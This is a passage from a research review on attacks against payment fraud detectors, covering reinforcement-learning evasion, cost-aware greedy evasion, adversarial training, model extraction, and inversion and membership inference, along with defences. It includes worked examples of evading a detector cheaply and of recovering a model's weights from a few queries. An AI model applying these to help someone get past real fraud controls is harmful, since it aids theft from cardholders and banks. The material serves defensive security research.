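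The attack learned almost nothing against the random forest. Its rate of 0.28 was no real gain over the 0.26 from imitation, and the forest already missed 18% of ordinary recorded frauds. A likely explanation is that a neural network adds up evidence, much as the toy model does, so a harmless-looking amount can offset a suspicious history that the attacker can't see. A decision tree can block on the history alone. Lunghi and colleagues are now working on models that deliberately rely on features the attacker can't control or see.

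Random forests aren't safe in general, though. On the real payments, the attack reached 0.64 against the forest, almost twice the imitation rate. That test is hard to interpret because the bank data had been disguised by mixing the original features together. The researchers chose at random which of these mixtures the attacker controlled, and a real fraudster couldn't set them directly.

Results on the easiest artificial dataset show most clearly that ordinary tests can miss a model's vulnerability to attack. The neural network and the random forest both had perfect precision and recall on recorded data. But with a quarter of the features fixed and half unknown, FRAUD-RLA got about 96% of its attempts past the neural network and about 3% past the forest.

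### What the simulation leaves out

FRAUD-RLA ignores the cost of losing a card. A decline earns a reward of 0, and the next attempt uses another card. If the fraudster instead used each card until its first decline, a pass rate of p would give an average of p / (1 − p) approvals per card. That is 49 against the neural network, where p is 98%, but only 0.4 against the random forest, where p is 28%. Including the price of cards would therefore barely affect the attack on the neural network but would probably make the attack on the forest pointless. The 49 is too high, because each approved payment on a card can raise the fraud score of the next. The simulation misses this because it generates a new, unrelated payment for each attempt. For the same reason, a shop's terminal never becomes suspect, however many frauds pass through it.

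The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on the model. The attack on the neural network was mostly succeeding within 300 attempts, which an organised group with a large batch of stolen cards might manage. The attack on the random forest had barely improved after 4,000.

Unlike real detectors, this one also never changes, which helps the attacker. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in production at Amazon that merges scores from several risk modules and adapts to changing fraudster behaviour. Lunghi and colleagues suspect that fraudsters could act faster than a model can adapt, though the pattern the fraudsters find may stop working after the next update. An update that arrives a week after a burst of 300 payments is too late to stop them, but it limits how long the attacker's policy stays useful.

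The balanced data, in which half the records were fraudulent, probably has the opposite effect and makes the simulated detector stricter than a real one. On the simulated payments, the forest had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.82, so it blocked about 4% of genuine payments. Among 10,000 live payments, 100 of them fraudulent, it would block 82 of the frauds and about 430 genuine payments. Few banks would accept that many false declines, and raising the threshold to reduce them would let more fraud through, with or without an adaptive attacker.

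The reward is the same for a 5-euro approval as for a 400-euro one, so a policy can reach 97% by learning to steal very little. Approvals are also immediate and final, with no investigator to freeze the card afterwards. And because the attack draws its values from bell curves, it can't handle choices such as the country or the type of shop. Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to real systems, but they see it as a step towards a testing tool.

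The figures are weak evidence of how much money a gang could steal. They are much better evidence of how the two models compare, since the same attacker, under the same favourable conditions, succeeded against only one of them.

### What real fraudsters do after a decline

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues argue that a goal fixed in advance, like FRAUD-RLA's, may not match what fraudsters want. They instead use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain recorded behaviour. Their records come from the payment company Ant International and cover about 26 million payments by 1.29 million users.

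Their model represents fraud as a sequence of attempts. For each one, the fraudster chooses a card, a device, an amount and a waiting time, knowing the outcomes of earlier attempts. The reward is a weighted sum of interpretable features, such as switching cards on the same device right after a risk rejection. Training compares simulated sequences with real ones and raises the weights of features that are less common in the simulated sequences.

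One sequence the method picked out shows rapid retries on several cards at a fixed amount, followed by more retries at a lower fixed amount. A rule built from this pattern matched only 3.95% of the sequences that ended in fraud, and 0.25% of those that ended in a genuine payment. This is among the more direct public evidence that some fraudsters adjust to declines. It doesn't prove that they were mapping a model's decision boundary, since lowering the amount is also a sensible reaction to a card with little money on it.

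Ant uses the reconstructed strategies to generate artificial fraud, which it adds to the training data. In a 30-day live trial on two production detectors, the share of all fraud that fell within the riskiest 2% of payments rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for the other. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented US$9,738 in losses, about $25 per payment.

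It is unclear how much of that gain came from imitating strategies. In tests on recorded data, the artificial fraud raised the same measure by 1.6 percentage points for the production detector, but repeating real frauds in the training data raised it by 1.1. With another detector, every kind of added fraud made the measure worse. The live trial compared the new training data only with data that had nothing added. It also measured how well the detectors caught the fraud that arrived during those 30 days, not how well they would withstand an attack like FRAUD-RLA.

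## Counting the attacker's costs and profits

FRAUD-RLA's reward does not include money. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) assigned a cost to every change to a payment and counted the attacker's profit. They began by criticising how researchers usually define an attack.

### Distance and price

The usual definition comes from research on images. The attacker has a record x with the true label y, and looks for an altered version x′ that makes the model as wrong as possible:

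maximise ℓ(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here f(x′) is the model's score, and the loss ℓ measures how far that score is from the truth. The condition keeps the perturbation small by limiting the distance between the two records to at most ε. That distance is the straight-line distance when p = 2 and the largest change to any one feature when p = ∞. For a photograph, a small ε means that a person wouldn't notice the alteration.

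In the toy model, moving a payment from night to day changes one input from 1 to 0, and lowering the amount from 600 to 599 euros also changes one input by 1. The distances are equal, but the first change lowers the sum by 0.8 and the second lowers it by 0.004. Rescaling the features would fix that mismatch, but the distance still wouldn't measure what each change costs the thief, who loses nothing by changing the hour and 175 euros by cutting the amount from 600 to 425.

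The size of a change is even harder to define for categorical features. Kireev and colleagues ask whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change. There is no sensible answer, but it does make sense to ask what the switch costs the attacker. Early research on attacking classifiers used costs, but most researchers dropped them once image classifiers became the main subject.

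### Budgets and profits

Kireev and colleagues replace the distance with a cost function c(x, x′), the money needed to turn one record into the other. They add up the cost of each changed feature. A cost-bounded attacker looks for any feasible record that the model misclassifies, subject to

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where ε is now a budget in dollars. Costs can describe things that distances can't. A change may be cheap in one direction and dear in the other, or impossible, in which case its cost is infinite.

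A fixed budget still treats all payments alike. The utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g(x), the money a successful attack brings in, and goes ahead only if the profit reaches some minimum τ:

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the changes don't affect the gain, this is the same as giving each payment its own budget, g(x) − τ. An attacker who wants at least 50 dollars of profit would spend up to 350 dollars to get a 400-dollar payment past the detector, up to 10 dollars for a 60-dollar payment, and would skip a 30-dollar one.

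### A greedy search, in money

The researchers use a greedy search to find an evasion. It tries every possible change to a single feature, computes how much each lowers the fraud score per dollar spent, makes the best change, and starts again from the new record. It stops when the model classifies the record as genuine or the money runs out.

Suppose a 300-dollar fraudulent payment has a weighted sum of 1.4 in an invented logistic model, which gives it a score of 0.80. A different device would lower the sum by 0.3, a different email domain by 0.8, and a different type of card by 1.6. At the prices Kireev and colleagues assumed in their test, changing the device would cost 10 cents, changing the email domain 20 cents, and changing the card type, which requires another stolen card, 20 dollars.

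| Round | Change tried | Price | Score afterwards | Fall in score per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Device | $0.10 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 1 | Email domain | $0.20 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 1 | Card type | $20.00 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Device | $0.10 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Card type | $20.00 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Card type | $20.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The search changes the email domain, then the device, and finally the card. The payment then passes at a total cost of 20.30 dollars, leaving a profit of 279.70. Changing only the card would have been enough, but the search favors low-cost changes, which added 30 cents. Its errors are typically this small. Against the neural network in the real test, its evasions cost on average 3% more than the cheapest possible ones. Across all the models, the median excess was zero, although a few evasions cost more than a hundred times the minimum.

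The example also shows two mistakes that a fixed-budget attacker can make and a utility-bounded attacker avoids. With a budget of 10 dollars, the fixed-budget attacker gives up on this payment, though spending another 10.30 would have earned nearly 280. With a budget of 30 dollars, it would spend 20.30 to get a 15-dollar payment through.

### Thirty cents of changes

The main test used a public dataset of about 600,000 transactions, released for a fraud-detection competition. The attacker could change the card type, email domain and device type, and the gain from a successful attack was the transaction amount. Kireev and colleagues attacked a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables of data.

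The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. It was highest for TabNet, where the attack could flip nearly every example the model had classified correctly. The attack's success rate against the logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower. However, the logistic regression's accuracy was only 62% before any attack, compared with 83% for XGBoost, which weakens the case for using it.

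Averaged over the three models, the attack flipped 45% of examples with a 10-dollar budget and 57% with a 30-dollar budget. On the assumed price list, 10 dollars can buy only a new device type and a new email domain, which together cost 30 cents. So the attacker could reach about four-fifths of the 30-dollar success rate by spending 30 cents or less per example.

The profit figures are less reliable than the success rates. They include the whole transaction amount as income, although a thief who resells the goods gets less. They also leave out the cost of the original card and of finding the evasion. The search uses the model's score after every trial change and can need thousands of scores, so a card thief would lose many cards along the way. At 20 dollars a card, a profit of 125 dollars covers six lost cards, while a profit of 10 dollars doesn't cover one. Kireev and colleagues suggest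 subtracting the expected loss due to detection from the gain, but they don't do this in their tests.

The test also simplifies what happens when an attacker switches cards. It treats a new card type as a change to one field, but in a live system a new card brings another customer's history, so the aggregated features change too, which may help or hurt the attacker.

### Training on attacked payments

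Adversarial training is the standard defence against evasion. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its loss on recorded examples. Adversarial training first alters each example in the way that hurts the current model most, within the attacker's limits, and then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the altered version. The model and the simulated attacker take turns until training ends. In symbols, with θ for the model's adjustable weights, the developer solves

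minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

The greedy search is too slow for the inner step, because it can take seconds per record and training needs a fresh attack on every record many times. Kireev and colleagues therefore let a category take fractional values, such as 70% of one email domain and 30% of another, and charge the price of the cheapest available change. The attack can then follow the slope of the loss in 20 small steps, moving back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The simplified attacker has every option the real one has, plus some impossible ones, so the model trains against a slightly stronger opponent. To defend against a utility-bounded attacker, Kireev and colleagues give each payment its own budget, which concentrates the protection on large payments.

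Making a model more robust lowers its accuracy. On the card data, accuracy was 75.5% with no defence and 68.5% with all three alterable features blanked out, which left an attacker nothing to change. Guessing would score 50%. A defence is worth having only if it is more accurate than the model without those features and harder to attack than the undefended one, which leaves a range of seven percentage points.

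Blanking the features worked better than training against a 30-dollar budget. This makes sense, because 30 dollars buys every change on the price list. A model trained against that attacker has to learn to ignore all three features, which blanking achieves directly. On another dataset, of automated Twitter accounts, blanking lowered performance by only 0.2 points, so the researchers didn't test their defence there. Any bank considering adversarial training could run the same simple comparison first.

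The data was balanced, as in the FRAUD-RLA tests, so the seven points show a trade-off but give little indication of how large it would be at a bank.

### When the defender imagines the wrong attacker

The training worked when it matched the attacker. On the card data, a cost-bounded attacker made substantial profits only by spending more than the budget the defender had assumed, and a utility-bounded attacker succeeded only by accepting a smaller profit than the defender had assumed.

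Mismatches were a bigger problem on a second dataset, of about 300,000 home-loan applications. The attacker could alter 28 of the 33 features, and the gain was the size of the loan. Prices ranged from 10 cents for changing the hour of the application to 10,000 dollars for raising an outside credit score by one step. Training against a fixed budget gave little protection from an attacker who weighed costs against gains. One model trained against an assumed budget of 4,000 dollars allowed the attacker a higher profit than the undefended model did.

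The likely reason is that 4,000 dollars is a lot to spend on a small loan but little on a large one. A model trained against that budget learns to rely on features that cost more than 4,000 dollars to change. An applicant for a loan of several hundred thousand dollars can afford to change those too, and the model may rely on them more heavily than it did before this training. Kireev and colleagues report the effect but don't test this explanation.

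Training against the profit-minded attacker, by contrast, also improved resistance to a fixed-budget attacker on both datasets. The researchers therefore recommend it when the defender doesn't know the attacker's aims. Even a version of this training that ignored any attack earning less than a million dollars cut attackers' success rate on loans by 40%, with no loss of accuracy.

The main tests assumed that the attacker couldn't change the gain, which fits card fraud badly because a card thief chooses the amount. When Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change it, the models trained to resist attacks were still harder to attack than the undefended one, but stronger training no longer reliably gave stronger protection.

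The choice of attack method can mislead a defender just as the choice of budget can. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained loan models against several attacks and tested each model against all of them. Training on an attack that follows the slope of the loss helped against other attacks of that type but much less against random corruption of the inputs. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and kept accuracy on unaltered applications.

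The effect of adversarial training also depends on the network. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked five neural networks before and after adversarial training, using another set of loan applications. Accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 70.3% for one network and from zero to 63.0% for another, but fell from 53.6% to 12.1% for a third. The accuracy of TabNet, which Kireev and colleagues had defended successfully, fell to zero even on unaltered applications. The comparison with Kireev and colleagues isn't exact, because the *TabularBench* attacks and training used distances instead of prices. Still, a bank can't assume that this kind of training has worked until it has attacked the trained model.

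### Better prices, better defences

A more detailed price list can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) priced every value of a category separately on the same card data. An address at one email provider might cost a few cents, while an address at another might cost 50 dollars because it comes with an internet subscription. Some providers no longer accept new users, so a fraudster can't get an address there at any price. Such an address is good evidence of a genuine customer, but a model trained to treat all email domains as cheap to change would learn to ignore it. The new method was better on both attacked and unaltered payments, with the larger gain on unaltered ones.

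The follow-up also addressed decision trees, which fraud detectors often use. Adversarial training doesn't suit them because their scores change in jumps and have no slope to follow. So the researchers first trained a neural network to turn each category value into a list of numbers, so that swapping values within the attacker's budget had little effect. They then merged values with nearly identical lists and trained ordinary trees on the result. If two email domains are merged, every tree treats them the same, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between them.

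When the attacker had a 10-dollar budget, the accuracy of LightGBM, a widely used tree model, on the card data rose from 53.9% to 78.5% under attack and fell from 81.2% to 79.3% on unaltered payments. The trade-off was worse on simulated card purchases with a 100-dollar budget, where accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 72.5% under attack and fell 3.5 points on unaltered purchases.

Another option is to choose features that are hard to fake. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, computed the lowest-cost evasion for phishing sites that four kinds of model had caught. The median cost was two units for all four, where one unit is roughly a change the operator can make within a day. Three easy-to-change features accounted for around 80 to 96% of the changes. The researchers then kept only eight features, mostly ones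 that take weeks to build up, such as the age of the web domain. The median stayed at two because one of the eight was the site's security certificate, which is easy to get, and nearly every evasion involved changing it.

Allagan and colleagues point out that if at least half of the frauds a model catches can get past it with a single change at the lowest price, the median evasion can't cost more than that price. They conclude that the features matter more than the model. That goes too far for payments, where the success of both FRAUD-RLA and the greedy search depended heavily on the type of model. Adversarial training can also raise the cost of evasion with the same features, by making the cheap change insufficient, and the phishing study didn't include any models trained that way. But the result is a good warning against adding one easily faked feature to an otherwise sound set.

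Some signals are expensive to fake because of how the fraud makes money. According to *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), large-scale fraud tends to collect its proceeds in a few places, and a detector that looks for those places remains useful even if its method is public. Fraudsters can spread the collection out, but that costs money or limits the scale of the fraud. Scattered, occasional fraud doesn't leave this pattern.

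### Who knows the prices

The defender has to estimate evasion costs that the attacker already knows. Kireev and colleagues took their 20-dollar card price from criminal markets and set the other prices by judging the effort involved. In the follow-up, they describe their prices as estimates meant to demonstrate the method and warn that real prices fluctuate.

One argument is that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands an attacker who pays 5 dollars for a card also withstands one who pays 20. That is right, but the lower the estimate, the more features the model has to ignore, and the closer its accuracy comes to that of the model with those features blanked out.

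Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, are more pessimistic. They prove for linear models that if the assumed costs are wrong at all, there is some population on which a classifier that is perfect under those costs may do no better than guessing under the true ones. They propose training against a range of plausible costs and minimising the worst result. The theorem concerns settings such as loans or university admissions, where deserving applicants also change their features to be accepted. A model may then rely on honest people making changes that turn out to be too costly for them. Cardholders mostly don't adapt to the fraud detector, so a lower bound on the attacker's costs is safer there. The bound must be low enough for every feature, because underestimating the price of a card doesn't make up for overestimating the price of an email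 address.

Other papers measure the attacker's costs in units other than money. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone has to set dollar costs by hand for each feature, and instead computes the attacker's effort from the data, using the number of changed features and the size of each change relative to that feature's normal spread. This works on any dataset, but it can't show that a new device type is 200 times cheaper than a new card. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) applied the cost-based training to network intrusion detection, but gave every change a cost of one unit and didn't check whether the altered traffic would still be useful to the attacker, which leaves the method close to simply counting changes.

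Allagan and colleagues measured the attacker's costs in time, and found that the order of the costs matters more than their exact values. Randomly raising or lowering every cost by up to 20% did not change the median cost of evasion. A fraud team that doesn't know exactly what a device change costs can still rank it as cheaper than a new card. Banks and card networks could probably estimate these costs more accurately, since Visa already analyses card data recovered from criminal markets, but Allagan and colleagues call converting time to market prices an open problem.

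Some errors in a price list matter more than others. An attacker with 10 dollars to spend is unaffected if an email address really costs 40 cents instead of the listed 20. But if a stolen card costs 8 dollars instead of the listed 20, the same attacker can afford every change on the list, and the success rate rises from 45% to 57% on the test's figures.

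## Copying a model and extracting secrets from it

A thief with a working copy of the model could run the greedy search on the copy without losing cards. The number of answers needed to build that copy, a process called model extraction, depends heavily on how much information each answer contains.

### Four unknowns, four payments

The toy model contains four numbers that an outsider doesn't know: the constant −4 and the weights for the amount, a new payee and night. Suppose an attacker knows that the model is a logistic regression on these inputs and sees the exact score of each payment. The score formula also works backwards:

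sum = ln(score / (1 − score))

Each scored payment therefore gives one linear equation in the four unknowns, and four suitable payments are enough:

| Payment | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 euros, familiar payee, day | 0.0266 | −3.6 |
| 600 euros, familiar payee, day | 0.1680 | −1.6 |
| 100 euros, new payee, day | 0.1091 | −2.1 |
| 100 euros, familiar payee, night | 0.0573 | −2.8 |

The second payment is 500 euros larger than the first and its sum is 2.0 higher, so each euro adds 0.004. A new payee adds 1.5 and night adds 0.8. Subtracting 0.4 for the first payment's 100 euros from its sum leaves the constant, −4. The attacker can now calculate that a night payment to a new payee passes below 425 euros, without having tried one. All four payments pass, so a limit on declines wouldn't have stopped the attack. The payments do have to vary in payee and time as well as amount, since four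 daytime payments to one familiar payee wouldn't reveal the weights for a new payee or for night.

Copying a logistic model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied such models perfectly with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial prediction services. Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost about 7 cents. Making a nearly perfect copy of a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries.

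Decision trees need a different method because their scores change in jumps. The researchers used the score to identify the branch that a record ends up in. They changed one feature at a time and noted where the score changed, which shows where the tree splits. Copying a tree trained on German credit records took 1,150 queries.

### When the answer is only yes or no

A bare approval or decline shows only whether the sum is below zero. Doubling all four numbers in the toy model would leave every decision unchanged, so the attacker can never recover the numbers. The limits are enough for evasion, though. A halving search between 0 and 2,000 euros narrows a limit to a range about 8 euros wide in eight probes. Three such searches find the limits for a familiar payee by day (1,000 euros), a new payee by day (625) and a familiar payee by night (800). A new payee therefore lowers the limit by 375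 euros and night lowers it by 200, which puts the limit for a new payee by night at 425, though this could be off by about 12 euros. The attacker has used 24 probes instead of four, and the model has declined eight of them.

The gap was wider in Tramèr and colleagues' tests, where an attack based on searches of this kind needed about 2,050 queries on average without scores, 50 times as many as with them. A method that needed fewer queries trained a rough copy, queried the points where the copy was least certain, and trained it again. It used 827 queries on average, and the final copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of tested inputs.

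If a card thief made those 827 queries as payments, half were declined, and the bank froze each card after two declines, the attack would use up about 207 cards. They would cost around 4,100 dollars at the 20 dollars per card that Kireev and colleagues assumed, which an organised group could afford. The larger obstacle is that the thief can't see all the model's inputs. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the attacker sets every input, from indirect queries, in which the provider computes the inputs from what the attacker submits. Their more efficient method still worked when the provider only converted categories into numbers, because the attacker can repeat that step. A thief with a stolen card can't recompute aggregated features without the customer's history.

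A fraudster also has little need for a full copy, since FRAUD-RLA got most payments past a neural network without copying it. Extraction makes more sense for someone who can query the model easily or plans many different frauds.

The copy doesn't have to be exact. Tramèr and colleagues describe research on image classifiers in which copies that agreed with the target about 80% of the time were good enough for evasions to transfer. That figure doesn't carry over to fraud. If a detector blocks 150 of 10,000 payments, a copy that approves everything agrees with it 98.5% of the time but is useless for testing evasions. The copy needs to agree with the detector near the decision boundary, where few ordinary payments fall.

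### What explanations give away

Banks and their suppliers may attach an explanation to a score to help staff understand it. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied explanations based on the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input. For the toy model's sum, the gradient is 0.004 for the amount, 1.5 for a new payee and 0.8 for night, whatever the payment. These are the model's weights, and the constant can be calculated from them and the payment's score, so one explained payment is enough to copy the model, instead of four.

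An attacker recovers a neural network more gradually. In a network with one hidden layer of h units, the gradient stays the same within a region of inputs and jumps where a unit switches on or off. Milli and colleagues search along a line for these jumps. Each jump reveals one unit's weights except for their sign, which they determine with further queries. The number of queries grows roughly as h × log h and doesn't depend on the number of input features.

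Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed the decision, for example "this payment would have passed at 424 euros". That amount is almost exactly the limit that the halving search uses eight probes to look for. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyses how to copy models from such explanations.

The explanation methods most common for tabular data may reveal less. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined an attack guided by SHAP rankings or by LIME, which also reports a range of values for each feature. It used six public datasets, none of them about fraud. Using the rankings to choose which features to vary worked no better on average than choosing at random. LIME's ranges raised agreement between the copy and the original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default these ranges come from the quartiles of a background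 dataset, not from the model. An attacker with a little similar data could therefore compute equally good ones, except when that data left out most of the classes.

Magara and colleagues then built an attack that used no explanations. It beat the explanation-guided attack by 7 points on average on data with continuous features, but did worse on purely categorical data. After 1,000 queries, its copies of random forests agreed with the originals 91% of the time on crop data and 73% on handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that forests would be harder to copy, which fits the result on digits better than the result on crops.

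The attack assumes the attacker sees the model's probabilities, knows its type and has at least one example of each class. Lunghi and colleagues consider surrogate attacks on card-fraud detectors very hard because criminals can rarely get labelled fraud data. Extraction eases that problem because the detector supplies the labels, but the attacker still needs realistic records to submit.

### Inferring facts about people

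*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) describes a model inversion attack that infers a patient's genotype using a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, partly from genes. The attacker had the model, the patient's background and final dose, and statistics on how common each value was. The attack tried each possible genotype and favoured those that were common and brought the model's recommendation close to the real dose. It reached up to 58% accuracy, against 36% without the model. It was only about 4 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so most of the gain came from the general link between genes and dose.

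A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked a decision tree built from a survey about steak and risk-taking to find out which respondents had admitted cheating on a partner. An attacker who could download the tree, including how many respondents followed each branch, made no false accusations but found only 21% of the cheaters, or about 12 of 57 based on the published percentages. An attacker who could only query the tree also found about 12 but falsely accused two people. On a larger survey about pornography, the attack on the downloaded tree again made no false accusations but exposed less than 1% of those who had said yes, and the attack with queries alone was wrong more often than right.

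The same researchers reconstructed faces from a recognition model that returned precise confidence scores. Given a person's name, the attack adjusted an image until the model was as confident as possible that the image showed that person. Skilled human judges then picked the right person from a line-up with close to 95% accuracy for the simplest of three models.

In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) cite an evaluation on tabular data in which attacks of this kind usually did worse than guessing the missing value from a small sample of similar data. They argue that some groups of people are much more exposed than the average suggests. In their tests on census data, the attack worked better the more strongly the secret attribute correlated with the model's output. An attacker can find the exposed groups by submitting each record with different values of the secret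 attribute and seeing how much the model's confidence changes. If the same holds for fraud models, the features most useful for detecting fraud would be the ones that leak most.

Explanations can also reveal data about the person whose payment the model is scoring, even if that person was never in the training data. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks through explanations, describes how to reconstruct the exact input to a linear regression from exact SHAP values. In the toy model, the SHAP value for the amount is 0.004 times the difference between the payment and the average payment. If the average is 100 euros and the SHAP value is 2.0, the payment was 600 euros. The same calculation would recover a customer's spending in the last seven days from a report meant to list only reasons.

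### Learning who was in the data

Membership inference is a narrower attack, in which someone who already has a complete record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. The original paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), trained a second model to distinguish the target's outputs on its training records from its outputs on other records. The attack reveals no new field of the record, but membership can itself be sensitive. If a model's training set contained only confirmed frauds, a match would show that someone had been a victim or a suspect.

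Researchers disagree about how serious a threat membership inference attacks are. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that they are weak privacy threats under realistic conditions, and that relying on them to measure privacy can lead developers to give up accuracy needlessly. But *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reports that, in tests on maternal health data, some of the records given to a tabular foundation model were highly vulnerable to membership inference. This kind of pretrained model reads a set of labelled records each time it makes a prediction, so a bank that used one to detect fraud would be feeding it customer records directly.

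### Does inversion help a fraudster?

Extraction shows a fraudster where a detector's decision boundary lies. Inversion is sometimes listed as an evasion method too, but it mostly doesn't help with evasion, because knowing a patient's genotype or a customer's habits doesn't reveal the boundary. Extraction usually helps with inversion, rather than the reverse. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that reconstructing all 40 people in a face-recognition model by querying it directly would take about 800,000 queries, while copying the model first and inverting the copy took 41,216.

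Inversion might still reveal what a typical genuine payment looks like, which a thief could then imitate. The face attack would not do this well, because the toy model's least suspicious payment is zero euros, made by day to a familiar payee. Even a good profile of genuine payments has limited value, because imitation did poorly in the FRAUD-RLA simulation when the attacker didn't know the customer and terminal features.

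Facts about one victim can be more useful to a thief. With the toy model's formula, a thief who gets a 500-euro night payment approved knows that the payee is familiar, and can send almost 800 euros instead of staying below 425. This uses inversion to help with evasion, but the thief must already have the formula.

*An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) points out that reconstructed training data might be good enough to train a surrogate. To copy a fraud model this way, an attacker would need to reconstruct a varied set of records, including some of the rare frauds, not just one typical example of each class.

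### Who has enough access

| Attacker | Can submit | Sees | Main obstacle to copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal with stolen cards | Real payments | Approval or decline | Unknown account history, lost cards |
| Merchant shown risk scores | Purchases at its own shop | A score per payment | Unknown activity at other shops |
| Client of a shared vendor | Possibly any record it likes | Scores, perhaps reasons | Contract, query logs |
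| Insider | Anything | Possibly the model itself | Internal access controls |

Most fraudsters encounter the model only at the checkout, which gives them the weakest access. A dishonest merchant would have much better access if the payment company showed it scores, because every genuine customer would add a scored example without any probing. If the merchant also worked out the model's formula, it could infer facts about those customers from their scores.

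A client that can send a vendor invented records is in nearly the same position as Tramèr and colleagues. It can query the model at little cost and get exact answers without moving any money. If several banks use the same model, a copy made through one of them is useful against all of them. Criminals could make a copy without becoming clients if they stole a client's login.

Insiders may not need extraction if they can steal the model file. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) treats this theft as a separate threat. The distinction matters for defence because rounding scores or counting queries doesn't stop an employee from copying the file. An insider might also know the rules and the threshold, which a copy of the model's scores wouldn't include.

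### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to return less detail. If the toy model rounded its scores to two decimals, a thief using the four payments would estimate the limit for a new payee at night at 461 euros instead of 425, and a payment just under that estimate would be declined. But a few more queries would average out much of the error. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals did not protect logistic models, and that even with two decimals, extraction worked far better than it did with yes-or-no answers. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of their decision trees. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding also sharply weakened the face reconstruction, though they didn't test attackers who adapt to it. A merchant that only needs to know which payments to review loses little from coarse answers, while a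 bank that sets its own threshold needs finer scores.

Query limits work best where honest users send few queries. A vendor's client may send millions of payments a day for scoring, and 41 extra queries, or even 11,125, would be hard to notice among them. Checking for unusual query patterns may catch cruder attacks, but the four payments used to solve the toy model look ordinary. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also lists ownership verification, which helps a company prove that someone else's model is a copy of its own. This is useful against a commercial rival but not against a criminal who never shows the copy to anyone.

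A detector can add random noise to make its answers less precise. If it draws fresh noise each time, an attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average away nine-tenths of the noise. Adding the same noise whenever an input is repeated prevents this, but the attacker can then average the answers for many slightly different payments.

Developers can also add the noise during training. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. Adding or removing the record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. This defends against membership inference but doesn't prevent extraction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The method is perfectly private, but anyone can still copy the model with d + 1 queries.

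In the warfarin study, differential privacy stopped inversion when ε was 1 or less. But in simulated trials, for ε up to 5, the noisier doses raised patients' risk of death and other serious harm by as much as 26% compared with giving everyone the same starting dose. Less is at stake in each fraud decision, but a fraud model learns from a small number of frauds, and noise strong enough to hide any single record would probably also hide the rarer kinds of fraud.

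## FraudBench: how the rules of a test change its verdict

A bank can look for weaknesses by attacking its own detector before criminals do, but the result can depend greatly on which altered payments it counts as successful evasions. Suppose an attack program starts from the toy model's blocked payment, 600 euros at night to a new payee, which has a sum of 0.7. If the program treats every input as an ordinary number, it may set "the payee is new" to 0.5. The sum falls to −0.05 and the payment passes, but the altered record isn't feasible, because a payee is either new or not. Setting the value to 0 also works, and that record is feasible, because many payments go to familiar payees. But a thief can't give the customer a history of paying the thief's account. Moving the payment to midday is feasible, and the thief can do it.

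Researchers have treated these limits inconsistently. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, counts 13 studies that handle unchangeable features, valid formats and relations between features together. Five others consider only formats, and another five only relations. In *FraudBench* (2026), Zeng, Bi and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by running the same attack on the same models under different rules.

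### One attack, four sets of rules

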